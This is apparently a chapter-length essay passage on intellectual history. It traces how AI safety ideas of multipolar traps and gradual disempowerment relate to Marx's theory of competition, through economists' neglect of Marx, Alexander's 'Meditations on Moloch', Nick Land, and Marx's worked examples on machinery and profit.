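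The two theories therefore share ancestors. The idea of competition that nobody controls runs from Malthus through Darwin and Dawkins to Bostrom without passing through Marx, who took up Malthus and Darwin separately and for his own purposes. The reference list in Bostrom's paper fits this, since it includes Malthus, three works by Hanson and a classic economic paper on why firms exist, but nothing by Marx. However, the list also omits Dawkins, although the paper discusses memes, and Olson, although the paper relies on free riding, so Marx's absence proves little on its own.

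One Marxist, Lewontin, did contribute to the evolutionary ideas, since Hendrycks uses his three conditions. Lewontin was open about his politics, and he and Richard Levins later dedicated their book *The Dialectical Biologist* to Engels. The conditions don't depend on his politics, though, and most biologists accept them.

The work in economics and international relations that structural AI risk drew on does discuss Marx, but as an opponent. Olson spent part of a chapter on Marx's theory of class. He argued that a rational worker would not join a revolution, because he would enjoy its benefits whether or not he had risked his life for it, and concluded that Marx's classes would not act as Marx expected. Waltz examined and rejected Lenin's theory that capitalism causes imperialism and war. Later writers could use Olson's account of free riding and Waltz's account of the structure of the international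 system without repeating their arguments against Marx and Lenin.

Marx appears even more plainly in the literature on technology. Dafoe cites Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), an essay collection whose publisher credits Marx with launching the modern debate on determinism. The collection reprints the Heilbroner essay that opens with Marx's line about the mills. The publisher adds that Marx's position has become "embedded in our culture". If that is true, people can pick up parts of it without reading him, and their reference lists would not show his influence.

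Independent invention thus explains the evolutionary line well. The strict version of that explanation fails for economics and international relations, because it requires a chain of sources free of Marx. The AI writers' immediate sources mostly leave him out, but the works a step or two further back argue with him. This is roughly what we would expect if the AI writers inherited the omission from their sources, which makes the habits of economists important.

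### How economists stopped arguing with Marx

Marx built *Capital* on the labour theory of value, which holds that the value of a commodity depends on the labour needed to make it. David Ricardo, the English economist from whom Marx took much of the theory, had already admitted in a letter that he could not explain why wine becomes more expensive after a few years in a cellar, where nobody works on it. In 1871, four years after *Capital*, William Stanley Jevons and Carl Menger proposed that a thing's value depends on how much people want one more unit of it, and most economists came to agree.

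Marx's system also had an internal difficulty, known as the transformation problem, which can be shown with two firms that each spend £100. The first spends £80 on machines and materials and £20 on wages, while the second spends £20 on machines and materials and £80 on wages. If workers produce £1 of surplus for every £1 of wages, the first firm makes £20 and the second makes £80. But competition tends to equalise profits, because investors move to the more profitable business. Each firm should therefore make £50 and sell its goods for £150, although the goods' labour value is £120 for the first firm and £180 for the second. Marx accepted this in the third volume of *Capital* and argued that competition merely redistributes the total surplus. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk replied that Marx had given up the theory of the first volume. Others pointed out that the firms also buy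 their machines at prices, not at labour values. Once the calculation allows for this, total profit can equal total surplus, or total prices can equal total values, but generally not both.

*The Mainstreaming of Marx* (Magness and Makovi, 2023) collects economists' judgments of Marx. In 1907, C. Violet Butler asked in an *Economic Journal* review, "Who should tilt at such a windmill?" John Maynard Keynes called *Capital* an obsolete textbook in 1925. In his 1962 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Paul Samuelson said that from the viewpoint of pure economic theory Marx could be regarded as "a minor post-Ricardian". Samuelson also did more than anyone to develop the theory of public goods that Olson relied on in 1965. He kept writing about Marx's transformation problem, but students who trusted his verdict had little reason to read *Capital*.

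These objections concern value and exploitation. They have little bearing on Marx's argument that a manufacturer must adopt his rivals' cheaper methods or go out of business, which is the argument that resembles the AI literature. Economists did not need Marx to explain this pressure because they could do so with ordinary supply and demand. When they set *Capital* aside because of its theory of value, they also set aside its account of competition.

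### Marx without the Russian Revolution

Marx is very prominent in academia outside economics. A 2013 ranking of 35,000 scholars that adjusted for differences between disciplines put him first. Magness and Makovi found *Capital* in 1,798 university syllabuses in 2015, more than included Adam Smith's principal work. *The Reputation of Karl Marx and the Soviet Revolution of 1917*, a 2023 post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, also says that economists seldom cite him, unlike other scholars. Magness and Makovi think the main cause of this prominence was the Bolsheviks' seizure of power in 1917.

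To test this, they needed to know how often books would have mentioned Marx if the Revolution had not happened. They took yearly figures from Google Ngram, which shows how often a name or phrase occurs in a large collection of printed books. They then built a "synthetic Marx" out of other writers, chosen from a list of 227 authors that included Marx himself. If *Y*ⱼₜ is the frequency of author *j* in year *t*, the synthetic Marx is

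*Ŷ*ₜ = *w*₁*Y*₁ₜ + *w*₂*Y*₂ₜ + … + *w*ₙ*Y*ₙₜ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A computer picks the weights that make the mixture follow the real Marx as closely as possible up to 1917, while also matching him on language, date and politics. After 1917 the weights stay fixed, and the gap between the real and the synthetic Marx is the estimated effect. In their own illustration, the mixture is 0.6 of Ferdinand Lassalle and 0.4 of Johann Karl Rodbertus, two German socialists. If Lassalle later scored 10 and Rodbertus 5, the synthetic Marx would score 8, and a real score of 20 would put the effect at 12.

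Magness and Makovi compared Marx with the synthetic Marx for 1917 to 1932, stopping before the Nazis drove many Marxist scholars abroad, and found a statistically significant gap. In *Measuring Marx*, written for the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, they also report that mentions of Marx tripled in the decade after 1917. That increase is relative to his own earlier level, whereas the estimated effect also depends on how mentions of the synthetic Marx changed over the same decade.

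The historian Joseph Francis disputed almost all of it. His *Should We Quantify Karl Marx?* (2024) argued that no mixture of other authors can stand in for Marx, and that a rising share of print measures fame more than intellectual influence. He also searched academic journals and concluded that Marx was well known in the decade before the Russian Revolution. Magness and Makovi's *In Defense of Synthetic Karl Marx* (2024) answered that he had misunderstood the method and that his journal counts were unreliable. Francis's *From Synthetic Marx to Synthetic Kafka* (2025) replied that their method, if anything, contradicts the claim that Marx was little known before 1917. Magness and Makovi's *Synthetic Karl Marx and His Clumsy Critic* (2025) accused him of basic errors and reported that the results survived further tests. Unpopular Front's newsletter essay *An Attempt at Intellectual Fraud*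 found it strange that the finding should count against Marx, since scholars had good reason to study him after 1917.

It would be surprising if the Revolution had *not* made Marx more famous, and the study makes a reasonable case that it did. The size of the effect is harder to trust. America entered the First World War in the same year, which may have changed how often English-language books mentioned German authors in general. How obscure he was beforehand is a separate question, and on this the counts in Magness and Makovi's own article help Francis. They searched 11 academic journals for mentions before 1917. Adding up their figures separately for the three economics journals gives this:

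| Mentions before 1917 | Marx | Henry George | John Stuart Mill | Herbert Spencer | Adam Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three economics journals | 92 | 70 | 103 | 48 | 453 |
| Eight other journals | 106 | 125 | 181 | 359 | 352 |

Economics journals before 1917 mentioned Smith far more often than Marx, but they mentioned Marx nearly as often as Mill, the leading English economist of the mid-nineteenth century, and more often than George, an American reformer with a large popular following. Many of the mentions of Marx were presumably hostile, but they show that economists did not ignore him from the beginning. The study cannot show when they stopped discussing him, because Google Ngram does not separate economists' books from others.

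For AI safety it matters more that the change was complete long before Hanson wrote about uploads in 1994. The phrase "creative destruction" shows how Marx's name can drop out. In their disempowerment paper, Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with "historical patterns of creative destruction" and cite Korinek and Stiglitz. Joseph Schumpeter, an economist who was not a socialist, made the phrase famous in 1942 as a name for how new products and methods ruin old firms. He introduced it by remarking that Marx had long ago stressed that capitalism never stands still. Economists kept the phrase but mostly forgot the acknowledgement, so AI writers who learnt the phrase from them had no reason to look for one.

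The explanation works less well for writers who drew on other disciplines. Critch mentions that he had recently learnt of "fields", sociologists' term for social spaces in which people's surroundings explain what they do. Much of that work goes back to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued with Marx's ideas throughout his career. In a 2006 survey that Magness and Makovi cite, more than a quarter of American sociologists called themselves Marxists. If AI safety researchers had learnt their social theory from sociologists, they would have encountered Marx's ideas early. Critch seems to have found the sociology only after he had most of his idea.

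## "Meditations on Moloch" and its links to Marx

Many AI safety writers first encountered the idea of ruinous competition in *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), a blog post about contests that leave every contestant worse off. The essay names the force behind these contests after a god to whom, in the Hebrew Bible, people sacrificed their children. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, posted it on 30 July 2014 on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which had many readers from LessWrong. The essay is long and mixes economics with poetry and a near-mystical experience on top of a tall building in Las Vegas, but one small example contains much of the argument.

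### The fish farms

A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month before losses from pollution. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, they earn nothing. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm installs one, each earns $700.

Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, which takes him from $700 to $999. His neighbours drop to $699. When *k* farms run without a filter, the monthly profits are

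with a filter: 700 − *k*

without a filter: 1,000 − *k*

| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter | Whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 301 | $399 | $699 | $489,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Steve gains $299 by switching off his filter, and so does every owner who follows him, however many have already done so. An owner who thinks only of his own profit should therefore never run a filter. But each switch-off costs the other 999 farms $1 apiece, so the farms together lose $700. Once 301 farms have switched off, even the owners without filters earn less than the $700 they started with.

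In the story, Steve notices the problem when 400 farms have switched off their filters and his own profit is down to $600. He gets everyone around the lake to sign a pact, except for a man called Mike. Mike earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they gradually start to copy him. Yet those who kept the pact were still much better off than if nobody filtered, when they would earn nothing. Even if only 301 owners trusted one another enough to filter, each would earn $1 a month more than if nobody did. The pact fails because there is no penalty for leaving. A fine of $300 a month would hold it together, and Alexander thinks governments can easily impose one. He took the example from his earlier piece against libertarianism, and calls it the core of his objection to that view.

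### Fourteen traps

The essay has fourteen such examples, which Alexander calls multipolar traps. In the typical case, a competitor can get ahead by giving up something that everyone values. The others have to give it up too or drop out, and at the end they are level again but without the thing they gave up. The examples fall roughly into these groups:

- Two come from game theory. One is the prisoner's dilemma. The other is the dollar auction, whose rules can lead someone to pay $10 for a one-dollar bill.
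- Four are economic. Besides the fish farms and the sweatshops, there are families who take a second job to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and governments that cut taxes and regulations to lure businesses away from their neighbours.
- Two are biological. Cancer cells outgrow the healthy cells around them and kill the body they live in. On a crowded island, rats that give up art to look for food outbreed the artistic rats, until no rat makes art.
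- Two concern whole societies. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers even if farming made for a worse life, and countries pay for weapons because their neighbours do.
- In the last four, the competition is weaker and leads to waste more than ruin. They are university education, scientific publishing, subsidies to corporations, and the US Congress. Only 9% of Americans liked Congress, but 62% of those who knew their own representative approved of that person.

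Alexander's sweatshop example is the closest to Marx. The owner runs a clothing business in a cutthroat industry and makes hardly any profit. He might like to pay his workers more or improve their conditions, but he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would drive him out of business. Many of those rivals may be kind people who want the same thing, but none of them can act on it without an ironclad guarantee that the others will not undercut him. Alexander concludes that companies under enough competition have to abandon every value except profit, and that no one inside such an industry can make it pay a living wage. In 1863, the Staffordshire potters had told the government much the same about children's working hours.

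Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply from a blog with libertarian sympathies, goes through the essay example by example. It objects that the sweatshop case assumes perfect competition, which hardly ever exists. Real companies merge or form cartels when competing gets too expensive, as PayPal and its rival X.com did in 2000. Sweatshops also pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere. And perhaps the owners don't care much about their workers, in which case low pay reflects what the owners want and nobody is in a trap. This last objection is the best, since a trap requires people who would rather behave differently, as the potters at least said they would.

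More generally, Nintil thinks Alexander assumes that people are 100% selfish, and that 95% would be enough to change the outcome. Taken literally, 95% would not save the lake, because an owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total. He will leave it running only if he values a neighbour's dollar at least about 30% as much as his own. Repeated interaction, which Nintil also stresses, is a better reason to expect cooperation. If all the owners threatened to switch off for good as soon as one of them did, Steve would give up $700 every month for a single gain of $299. But carrying out the threat would ruin the lake over a cheat who costs each of them a dollar, and Steve may well doubt that they would do it.

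The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards wondered whether Alexander had ignored the work of the anthropologist Joe Henrich and the economist Robert Frank, who both study why people cooperate more than narrow self-interest predicts. The title of Zvi Mowshowitz's later LessWrong post, *Moloch Hasn't Won*, is itself a fair objection. If competition steadily destroys everything people value, less of it should be left by now.

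### What holds the traps back

Alexander saw this problem and gave four reasons why things are not much worse. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals there briefly have more food than they can eat, and he thinks people now live in a similar period of plenty. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who doesn't let his slaves sleep gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each. The third is that companies and politicians have to satisfy customers and voters in order to win. The last is coordination, mostly through governments but also through guilds, religions and gentlemen's agreements.

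Alexander explains the third reason with a coffee plantation in Ethiopia, whose owners would cut any cost they could to beat other plantations. Competition protects customers and workers up to a point, because Americans won't buy bad coffee and Ethiopians won't work there if the pay or conditions are too poor. Alexander then imagines changes that weaken this protection. The plantations start using a pesticide that makes their customers ill without the customers knowing why. A baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, and wages fall. Finally, someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than people do, and the company fires all its workers. Once profit no longer depends on the workers' welfare, all the pressure to maintain that welfare disappears.

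Kulveit and colleagues called this implicit alignment more than ten years later. Alexander also reaches much the same conclusion as they do. People whom robots can outcompete have no value as workers, and without wages they have little value as customers, so "capitalism has passed them by". He adds that a few owners of robots might still do well.

Technology also weakens the other three restraints. Minds that can copy themselves would soon use up any spare resources. Drugs and tracking devices would remove some of the limits that once protected slaves, and robots would remove all of them. Coordination works only while those who coordinate have most of the force, and a superintelligence would have more than everyone else combined. Alexander also worried that people were building ways to trade that no government could trace or stop, and that they would regret it after some disaster with biological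 weapons.

Alexander first considers two smaller remedies. One is an absolute monarch, who he suggests has won every competition and so has no reason to sacrifice anything to the next one, though the monarch may turn out to be a Stalin. (It is doubtful that monarchs escape competition, because a king spends much of his time keeping his generals and officials loyal.) The other is for a country to shut out harmful competition, but it would still have to deal with foreign armies and cheaper foreign goods. Alexander therefore wants a "Gardener" over the entire universe. This would be a superintelligence that shares human values and gets so far ahead that no rival can ever challenge it, which would make it a machine version of Bostrom's singleton.

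Alexander relies on the first such machine improving itself too quickly for anyone to catch up, and admits that having several at once would be a catastrophe. A more immediate problem is that companies or governments racing to build the Gardener would be in a multipolar trap themselves, under pressure to give up safety in order to compete.

### The passages on capitalism and Marx

The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", whose second part denounces Moloch at length. Near the start of the essay, Alexander remarks that many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. He agrees that capitalism is "a big piece" of it, but thinks that it doesn't quite fit. His reasons at this point are jokes. He replaces "Moloch" with "capitalism" in some of the poem's stranger lines, such as one about a cloud of sexless hydrogen, which turns them into nonsense.

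His list suggests a more serious reason. Capitalism is the fifth of fourteen examples, and others involve rats and cancer cells. If the same pattern occurs without markets, capitalism can't be its general cause. Capitalism could still cause most of the cases that matter for AI, where the competitors are largely companies, so the argument justifies a wider name than "capitalism" without making theories of capitalism irrelevant.

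Just after the coffee plantation example, Alexander argues that business owners can do harm without being greedy, because any owner who refuses will lose out to one who doesn't. He adds in brackets that, as far as he can tell from his "very little knowledge of Marx", Marx understood this very well, and that people do him a disservice when they summarise him as saying that capitalists are greedy.

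"Meditations on Moloch", which gave AI safety its most popular name for the problem, mentions Marx favourably. Alexander therefore knew of the parallel and was willing to name Marx, but by his own account he knew too little about Marx's theory to use it. His sources appear in what looks like an earlier version of the essay, which opens with his reading for that month: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ginsberg's poem, and a piece by the philosopher Nick Land. Marx is not on the list, though Ginsberg and Land both have some connection with him.

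### Marx's Moloch and Ginsberg's

Marx himself had compared capital to Moloch, in the manuscripts that became *Theories of Surplus Value*. Jairus Banaji dates the passage, which is about lending, to October or November 1862 in *Allen Ginsberg*, an essay on the website of the Marxist journal *Historical Materialism*. A manufacturer who borrows £100 has to buy materials, employ people and sell what they make before he can pay back £105. The lender sees only money turning into more money, abbreviated M–M′. Marx calls this "the consummate automatic fetish", because growth now looks like a natural property of money, just as bearing pears is a property of a pear tree.

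With compound interest, the lender's claim grows faster every year. Marx writes that capital in this form appears as a Moloch "demanding the whole world as a sacrifice", whose demands always go unmet through some mysterious fate. The real reason is arithmetic, because compounding eventually produces a debt that no economy could pay. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx makes fun of Richard Price, an eighteenth-century writer on finance, who calculated that a penny lent at 5% when Christ was born would have grown by Price's time to be worth 150 million Earths of solid gold.

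This idea differs from Alexander's. The passage has a lender and a borrower, but no rivals giving something up to keep pace with each other. Marx is also describing how capital *appears* once people forget where interest comes from, and he wants to dispel the illusion. Alexander knows that Moloch doesn't exist, but thinks it helps to imagine the system as an agent because people then notice how little it behaves like one.

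Marx referred to Moloch again in his 1864 inaugural address for the International Working Men's Association, this time in a context closer to the sweatshop example. He was attacking manufacturers who said that shorter working hours would ruin British industry. He wrote that Moloch's worshippers had killed children only on special occasions and had shown no particular preference for the children of the poor.

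Ginsberg probably took nothing from the 1862 passage. He wrote "Howl" in 1955, and the full English translation of *Theories of Surplus Value* came out only between 1963 and 1971. The 1864 address was in English from the start, so he could have seen that. But Moloch was a familiar image that writers could use without borrowing it from one another. Gustave Flaubert's novel *Salammbô*, in which the people of Carthage burn children for the god, appeared in the same autumn as Marx's note.

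Banaji reports that Ginsberg, in his notes to the poem, credited the word to Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927) and the image to a drug-induced vision of the upper floors of a San Francisco hotel. In the film, the hero watches a huge machine turn into the face of Moloch and swallow the workers who serve it. The scene could easily be a Marxist picture of a factory, but the film ends with the master of the city shaking hands with his foreman, and Marx didn't believe in that kind of peace between the classes.

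Ginsberg grew up around Marxism. His mother Naomi was a Communist, and according to EBSCO's *America by Allen Ginsberg*, the speaker of his poem "America" remembers her taking him to Communist cell meetings and boasts of reading Marx. The Poetry Foundation's *Footnote to Howl* calls both "the fifth International" and "the Angel in Moloch" holy in one line. The Internationals were worldwide associations of socialists. Marx addressed the first in 1864, and there had been only four by 1955.

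Banaji reads the second part of "Howl" as a portrait of American capitalism as a total system, with its banks, oil, draft, and judges, who had sent the Communists Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to their deaths in 1953. That's plausible, but Ginsberg later said that the whole poem was in a sense addressed to his mother, whose mental illness had dominated his childhood. Her illness may have shaped Moloch the "incomprehensible prison" as much as her politics did.

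Ginsberg took the name from Lang, and Alexander took it from Ginsberg, and both acknowledged their source. Marx also wrote of Moloch, but the name did not come from him. Ginsberg's Communist childhood does connect "Howl" to Marx, but through the poem's anger and not through any theory, since the poem does not describe competitors undercutting each other. Alexander supplied the theory himself and, judging by his fish farm example, got it from arguing with libertarians.

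### Nick Land

Nick Land is the only source on Alexander's list whose ideas about capital go back to Marx. He taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and drew heavily on *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) by the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They described capitalism as a force that frees money, people and desires from older customs, then binds them again in new ways. From the third volume of *Capital* they took the argument that the real barrier to capital is capital itself, which overcomes each of its limits only to run into them again on a larger scale. They also suggested, briefly and cryptically, that the right response might be to speed the process up.

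Land embraced that suggestion. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from human resources. This resembles Marx's automatic subject, but Land left out the workers' revolution and had no wish to stop the process. He later moved to the far right and became a leading figure in neoreaction, an online movement against democracy.

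On paper, a line of descent runs from Marx to Deleuze and Guattari, then to Land, and then to Alexander. But Alexander discusses Land's idea of "Gnon", not "Machinic Desire" or Land's theory of capital. Land made the name from the phrase "Nature and Nature's God" and used it for the hard facts that a society ignores at its peril. He thought that societies should submit to Gnon. Another neoreactionary, Warg Franklin, listed Gnon's "Four Horsemen" as capitalism, war, evolution and memetics (the spread of ideas by copying), and Alexander recognised these as the processes he had been describing.

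Alexander thinks that Land saw nearly everything but reached the wrong conclusion because he missed the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If that is right, nothing guarantees that whatever wins the competition will be wise or worth having, and helping it win would be a terrible mistake. Land is mainly an opponent in the essay. He may also have given Alexander some of his sense that an inhuman process is at work behind history, though Bostrom and Hanson could have supplied that too. The hosts of Very Bad Wizards asked whether the essay was a little too friendly to Land, which suggests that he is easier to notice in it than Marx is.

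### Alexander's reviews of books on Marx and socialism

The most direct link between Alexander and Marx is Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Singer on Marx* (2014), which appeared on 13 September, about six weeks after the essay. It discusses a short introduction to Marx by the philosopher Peter Singer, and most of it is harsh. Alexander had always assumed that Marx planned communism badly, but he learnt from Singer that Marx refused on principle to plan it, trusting that the details would be worked out in the course of history once capitalism was gone. (Marx did sketch a system of labour certificates in 1875, but only in a few paragraphs.) Alexander also attacks the idea that greed is a product of capitalism and that people would therefore stop wanting more than their share after the revolution, though he notes that Marxists disagree about whether Marx believed this.

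One passage in Singer made him more sympathetic. In Singer's example, fifty thousand people from a suburb each choose to drive to work, and the road is so full that ten miles takes an hour. If they all took the bus, the trip would take twenty minutes, but nobody gains by switching alone. Singer says Marx saw that capitalism works like this. People make countless free choices, and the result is a society that no one has chosen, "not even the capitalists".

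Alexander writes that he had been looking for this insight for about fifteen years, since he first came across libertarianism. He had worked it out only in the last year or so, and he first wrote it up fully in "Meditations on Moloch". He adds that when he was younger he had read the part of Marx about capitalists competing each other into the ground whether they wanted to or not. He remembers dismissing it because this had not happened, and missing the more general point.

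This admission complicates the case for independent invention, because Alexander had read the passage. He remembers reaching the idea another way, and his old objections to libertarianism support his account. But nobody can rule out that the passage, which he had rejected years earlier, made the idea easier to find. The question hardly matters for the later AI writers who took the idea from him, because they received it as his own.

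Alexander gives two reasons for not crediting Marx with the insight. One is that Marx seems too confused to have grasped the pattern, and may only have noticed one useful example of it. As evidence, Alexander points out that Singer had to invent the commuters instead of quoting Marx. This evidence is weak, because Marx did have real examples, including the Staffordshire potters and the Blackburn mill owners, but a short introduction like Singer's has no room for them.

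His second reason, which is stronger, is that others had the idea first. Malthus wrote before Marx was born, and economists understood the problem of overgrazed commons by 1833. Alexander also quotes a long passage that John Stuart Mill published some twenty years before *Capital*. Mill supposes that all factory workers would be better off working nine hours a day for nearly the same pay as for ten. A worker who insists on nine hours while others work ten will lose his job or a tenth of his wages, so the workers need a law to get what they all want. This argument has the same form as the fish farm example. But the fact that Mill wrote first does little to explain why AI safety writers leave Marx out. If they were crediting whoever came first, they would cite Mill, and *Gradual Disempowerment* cites nothing older than 1961.

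The review's most interesting criticism is that Marx took coordination for granted. Alexander thinks Marx assumed workers could naturally cooperate once the capitalists were gone. But free riders and overused commons would still exist without capitalists, so any replacement for capitalism has to deal with them better than capitalism does. The example of the potters doesn't answer this criticism, because it shows only that Marx understood why *employers* could not cooperate. In the comments, a reader called Multiheaded defended socialism as "a direct assault upon Moloch" and complained that the ideologies of capitalism discourage people from even trying to restrain him.

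Alexander returned to the question on 24 September in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Red Plenty* (2014), about Francis Spufford's partly fictional history of Soviet planning. He had wanted to read the book since seeing a passage from it on a blog. The passage paraphrases Marx's nightmare of capitalism, in which prices act on the world like independent powers and people and things whirl together in a "zombie dance". Alexander says the passage appealed to his interest in poetic allegories for coordination problems. He doesn't say whether he saw the passage before he wrote about Moloch.

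In one of Spufford's stories, a tyre factory has a machine that can make 100,000 tyres a year and a government order to make 150,000. The managers can't admit the mistake without offending their superiors, so they wreck the machine in the hope of getting a newer model. But the machine's makers have cancelled that model because it weighs less than the old one, and the government measures their output by the kilogram. Everyone responds sensibly to their own incentives, even though there is no market. Alexander writes that Moloch had done a "judo move" on the Soviets who set out to destroy him. Spufford's book also made Alexander realise, to his surprise, that he found communism very attractive as an engineering problem.

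A month later, on 24 October, Alexander (2014) joked in *Book Review: A Future for Socialism* that the economist John Roemer had proved socialism compatible with prosperity, so long as "socialism" means capitalism. In the opening lines of Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Inventing The Future*, he told readers that the book, which is about life after capitalism, was communist. He published three reviews on Marx and socialism within six weeks, so he was probably not trying to keep Marx away from his audience. He concluded that Marx was partly right but not much use.

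### How the name travelled

AI safety researchers soon noticed the essay. *Moloch*, an early reply on LessWrong, said that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, might research the idea. One commenter on the reply found the essay too long to keep in mind, so they posted notes on it and summed up Moloch as a coordination failure.

By 2025 the name could appear in a title without explanation. The linguistics blog Language Log discussed an AI paper called "Moloch's Bargain" in a post titled *"Moloch's bargain"?*. The blogger couldn't see what a Canaanite god had to do with the paper's subject until he found Alexander's essay in the bibliography, and through it Ginsberg's poem. This is a small case of inherited omission, but it differs from the economists' version because Alexander did mention Marx. His readers repeated the name Moloch without his remark about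 Marx.

Some of them now use Moloch as an argument against Marx. In Honest Signals' *Of Marx and Moloch*, a self-described socialist recounts trying to win over effective altruists, who try to do good as cost-effectively as possible, and failing completely. *When Marx Meets Moloch* (2025), which appears to be a commentary on that story, lists its lessons, including that bad incentives and coordination failures explain social problems far better than a conspiracy of capitalists does. One convert's story is weak evidence of what effective altruists in general believe. The argument also relies on a reading of Marx as blaming greedy capitalists, which Alexander had warned in 2014 was unfair to him.

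## Where the two theories agree and where they part

AI safety researchers may leave Marx out because they need a different theory. Researchers often cite work to disagree with it, so this would explain the missing citations only if the two theories were so different that knowing Marx's didn't help in thinking about theirs.

### Rivals who must follow

The two theories come closest where competition forces firms to adopt something new. In chapter 12 of *Capital Volume One*, Marx gives an example in old British money, in which 12 pence (12d) made a shilling (1s). A worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up 6d of materials and tools and sells for 12d. The worker's wage is 5s a day, which leaves the owner 1s.

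One manufacturer then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same time. By Marx's reckoning, each now contains only 9d worth of materials and labour, although the going price is still 12d. The manufacturer has twice as many articles to sell, so he attracts buyers by charging 10d. Marx works out what this manufacturer gains, and his figures also show what happens to everyone else:

| Method | Price | Daily sales | Materials and tools | Wages | Left for the owner |
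|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, before the change | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| New, used by one firm | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| Old, at the lower price | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | –1s |
| New, used by every firm | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

The innovator triples his daily surplus. A rival still using the old method who has to match his price loses 1s a day, and must either copy him or close. Once every firm uses the new method, the price falls to 9d and each owner's daily surplus returns to 1s.

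Kulveit and colleagues describe firms as being in the same position when a competitor hands its decisions to AI. They add that the law makes the cost difference larger. Employers must pay social security contributions for people and meet minimum-wage and safety rules, but they face few such costs for AI systems.

A multipolar trap also requires that everyone ends up worse off, and it is not obvious that anyone does here. Unlike a fish farmer who switches off his filter, the innovator gave up nothing he valued. Customers get cheaper goods, and the owners are back where they started, at least in shillings per worker.

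The owners' percentage return has fallen. An owner used to make 1s on a daily outlay of 11s, or 9.1%. The innovator made 17.6% for a while, and afterwards everyone makes 1s on 17s, or 5.9%. *The Law Itself*, a commentary on the third volume of *Capital*, describes this version of the argument, in which firms must adopt the new technology to stay in the market and the general rate of profit falls as a result. That would be a trap for capitalists, but investors would leave an industry that paid 5.9% when others paid 9.1%, and the price would rise to about 9¼d, which restores the old return. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved more generally that if real wages stay the same, a technique that cuts a firm's costs at current prices cannot lower the general rate of profit once everyone uses it.

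Marx himself concludes in the chapter that capitalists as a group gain. When shirts or other things that workers buy become cheaper, wages can fall without workers consuming any less. In Marx's figures, the daily wage drops from 5s to 3s, and every owner's surplus rises from 1s to 3s. A manufacturer who makes shirts cheaper need not have intended this. The workers have the same goods as before but a smaller share of what they produce, and their working day is no shorter. Marx remarks that a man who makes ten times as many articles may still work the same 12 hours, or longer.

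Marx describes two kinds of competition. Competition over working hours, as in the Staffordshire potteries, is a multipolar trap. Competition over technique benefits the owners and leaves workers relatively worse off. AI could combine the two, since a firm that adopts it gets cheaper production while people in general lose some influence over the economy. On this step, at least, the two theories are close enough that Marx is worth citing.

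### Capital without workers

The largest disagreement is about labour. Marx thought that machines and materials only pass on the value they already have, which "merely re-appears" in the product. New value comes from people working. If *C* is spending on machines and materials, *V* is wages and *S* is surplus-value, the rate of profit is

*S* / (*C* + *V*)

and *S* can never be more than the value that workers add. In the example a worker adds 6s a day, so even one who could live on air would yield a surplus of no more than 6s.

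Machinery therefore has two opposite effects on profit. According to *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, it raises the rate of surplus-value but reduces the amount, because the same capital employs fewer workers. In *Capital*, Marx compares 24 men who each give their employer one hour of unpaid labour a day with two men who replace them. The two could match those 24 hours only by working 12 hours each without pay. *Capital Vol. III* treats the growth of machinery relative to labour as a law of capitalist production, and derives the falling rate of profit from it. If no workers were left, *S* would be zero and M′ would be no larger than M.

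Marx took this idea to its conclusion in the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages in the notebooks now called the *Grundrisse*. He imagines an automatic system of machinery that workers merely watch over. Wealth comes to depend much more on science, which he calls the "general intellect", than on hours worked. Capitalist production keeps reducing the labour it needs, but wealth is still measured by labour time. Marx expected this contradiction to break up production for exchange and give people time to develop themselves. The same notebooks contain his first account of the falling rate of profit, which the editors of his 1861–63 manuscripts date to February and March 1858. A full English translation of the *Grundrisse* came out only in 1973.

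The disempowerment thesis assumes similar machines but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, labour's share of income falls towards zero while the economy keeps growing, and eventually almost all activity might serve AI operations such as building more computing infrastructure. In their simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so rising wages would not show that workers are safe.

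The LessWrong post *The benevolence of the butcher* explains the change with multiplication. Capital can make a worker's labour worth a thousand times more, but a thousand times zero is zero, so owners have always needed workers. AI that can do everything a person can would end that need. If 10,000 people owned all such AI and the accompanying robots, they could trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

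Marx considered a similar argument from economists who denied that capitalism could produce too much, since capitalists could always exchange and consume their goods among themselves. He replied in *Capital Vol. III Part III* that these economists had lost sight of the purpose of capital, which is to expand its value, not to be consumed. This answers the economists, but it would not help the people outside the group of 10,000. Owners who used their robots only to live well would no longer be capitalists in Marx's sense, but everyone else would still have nothing the owners wanted.

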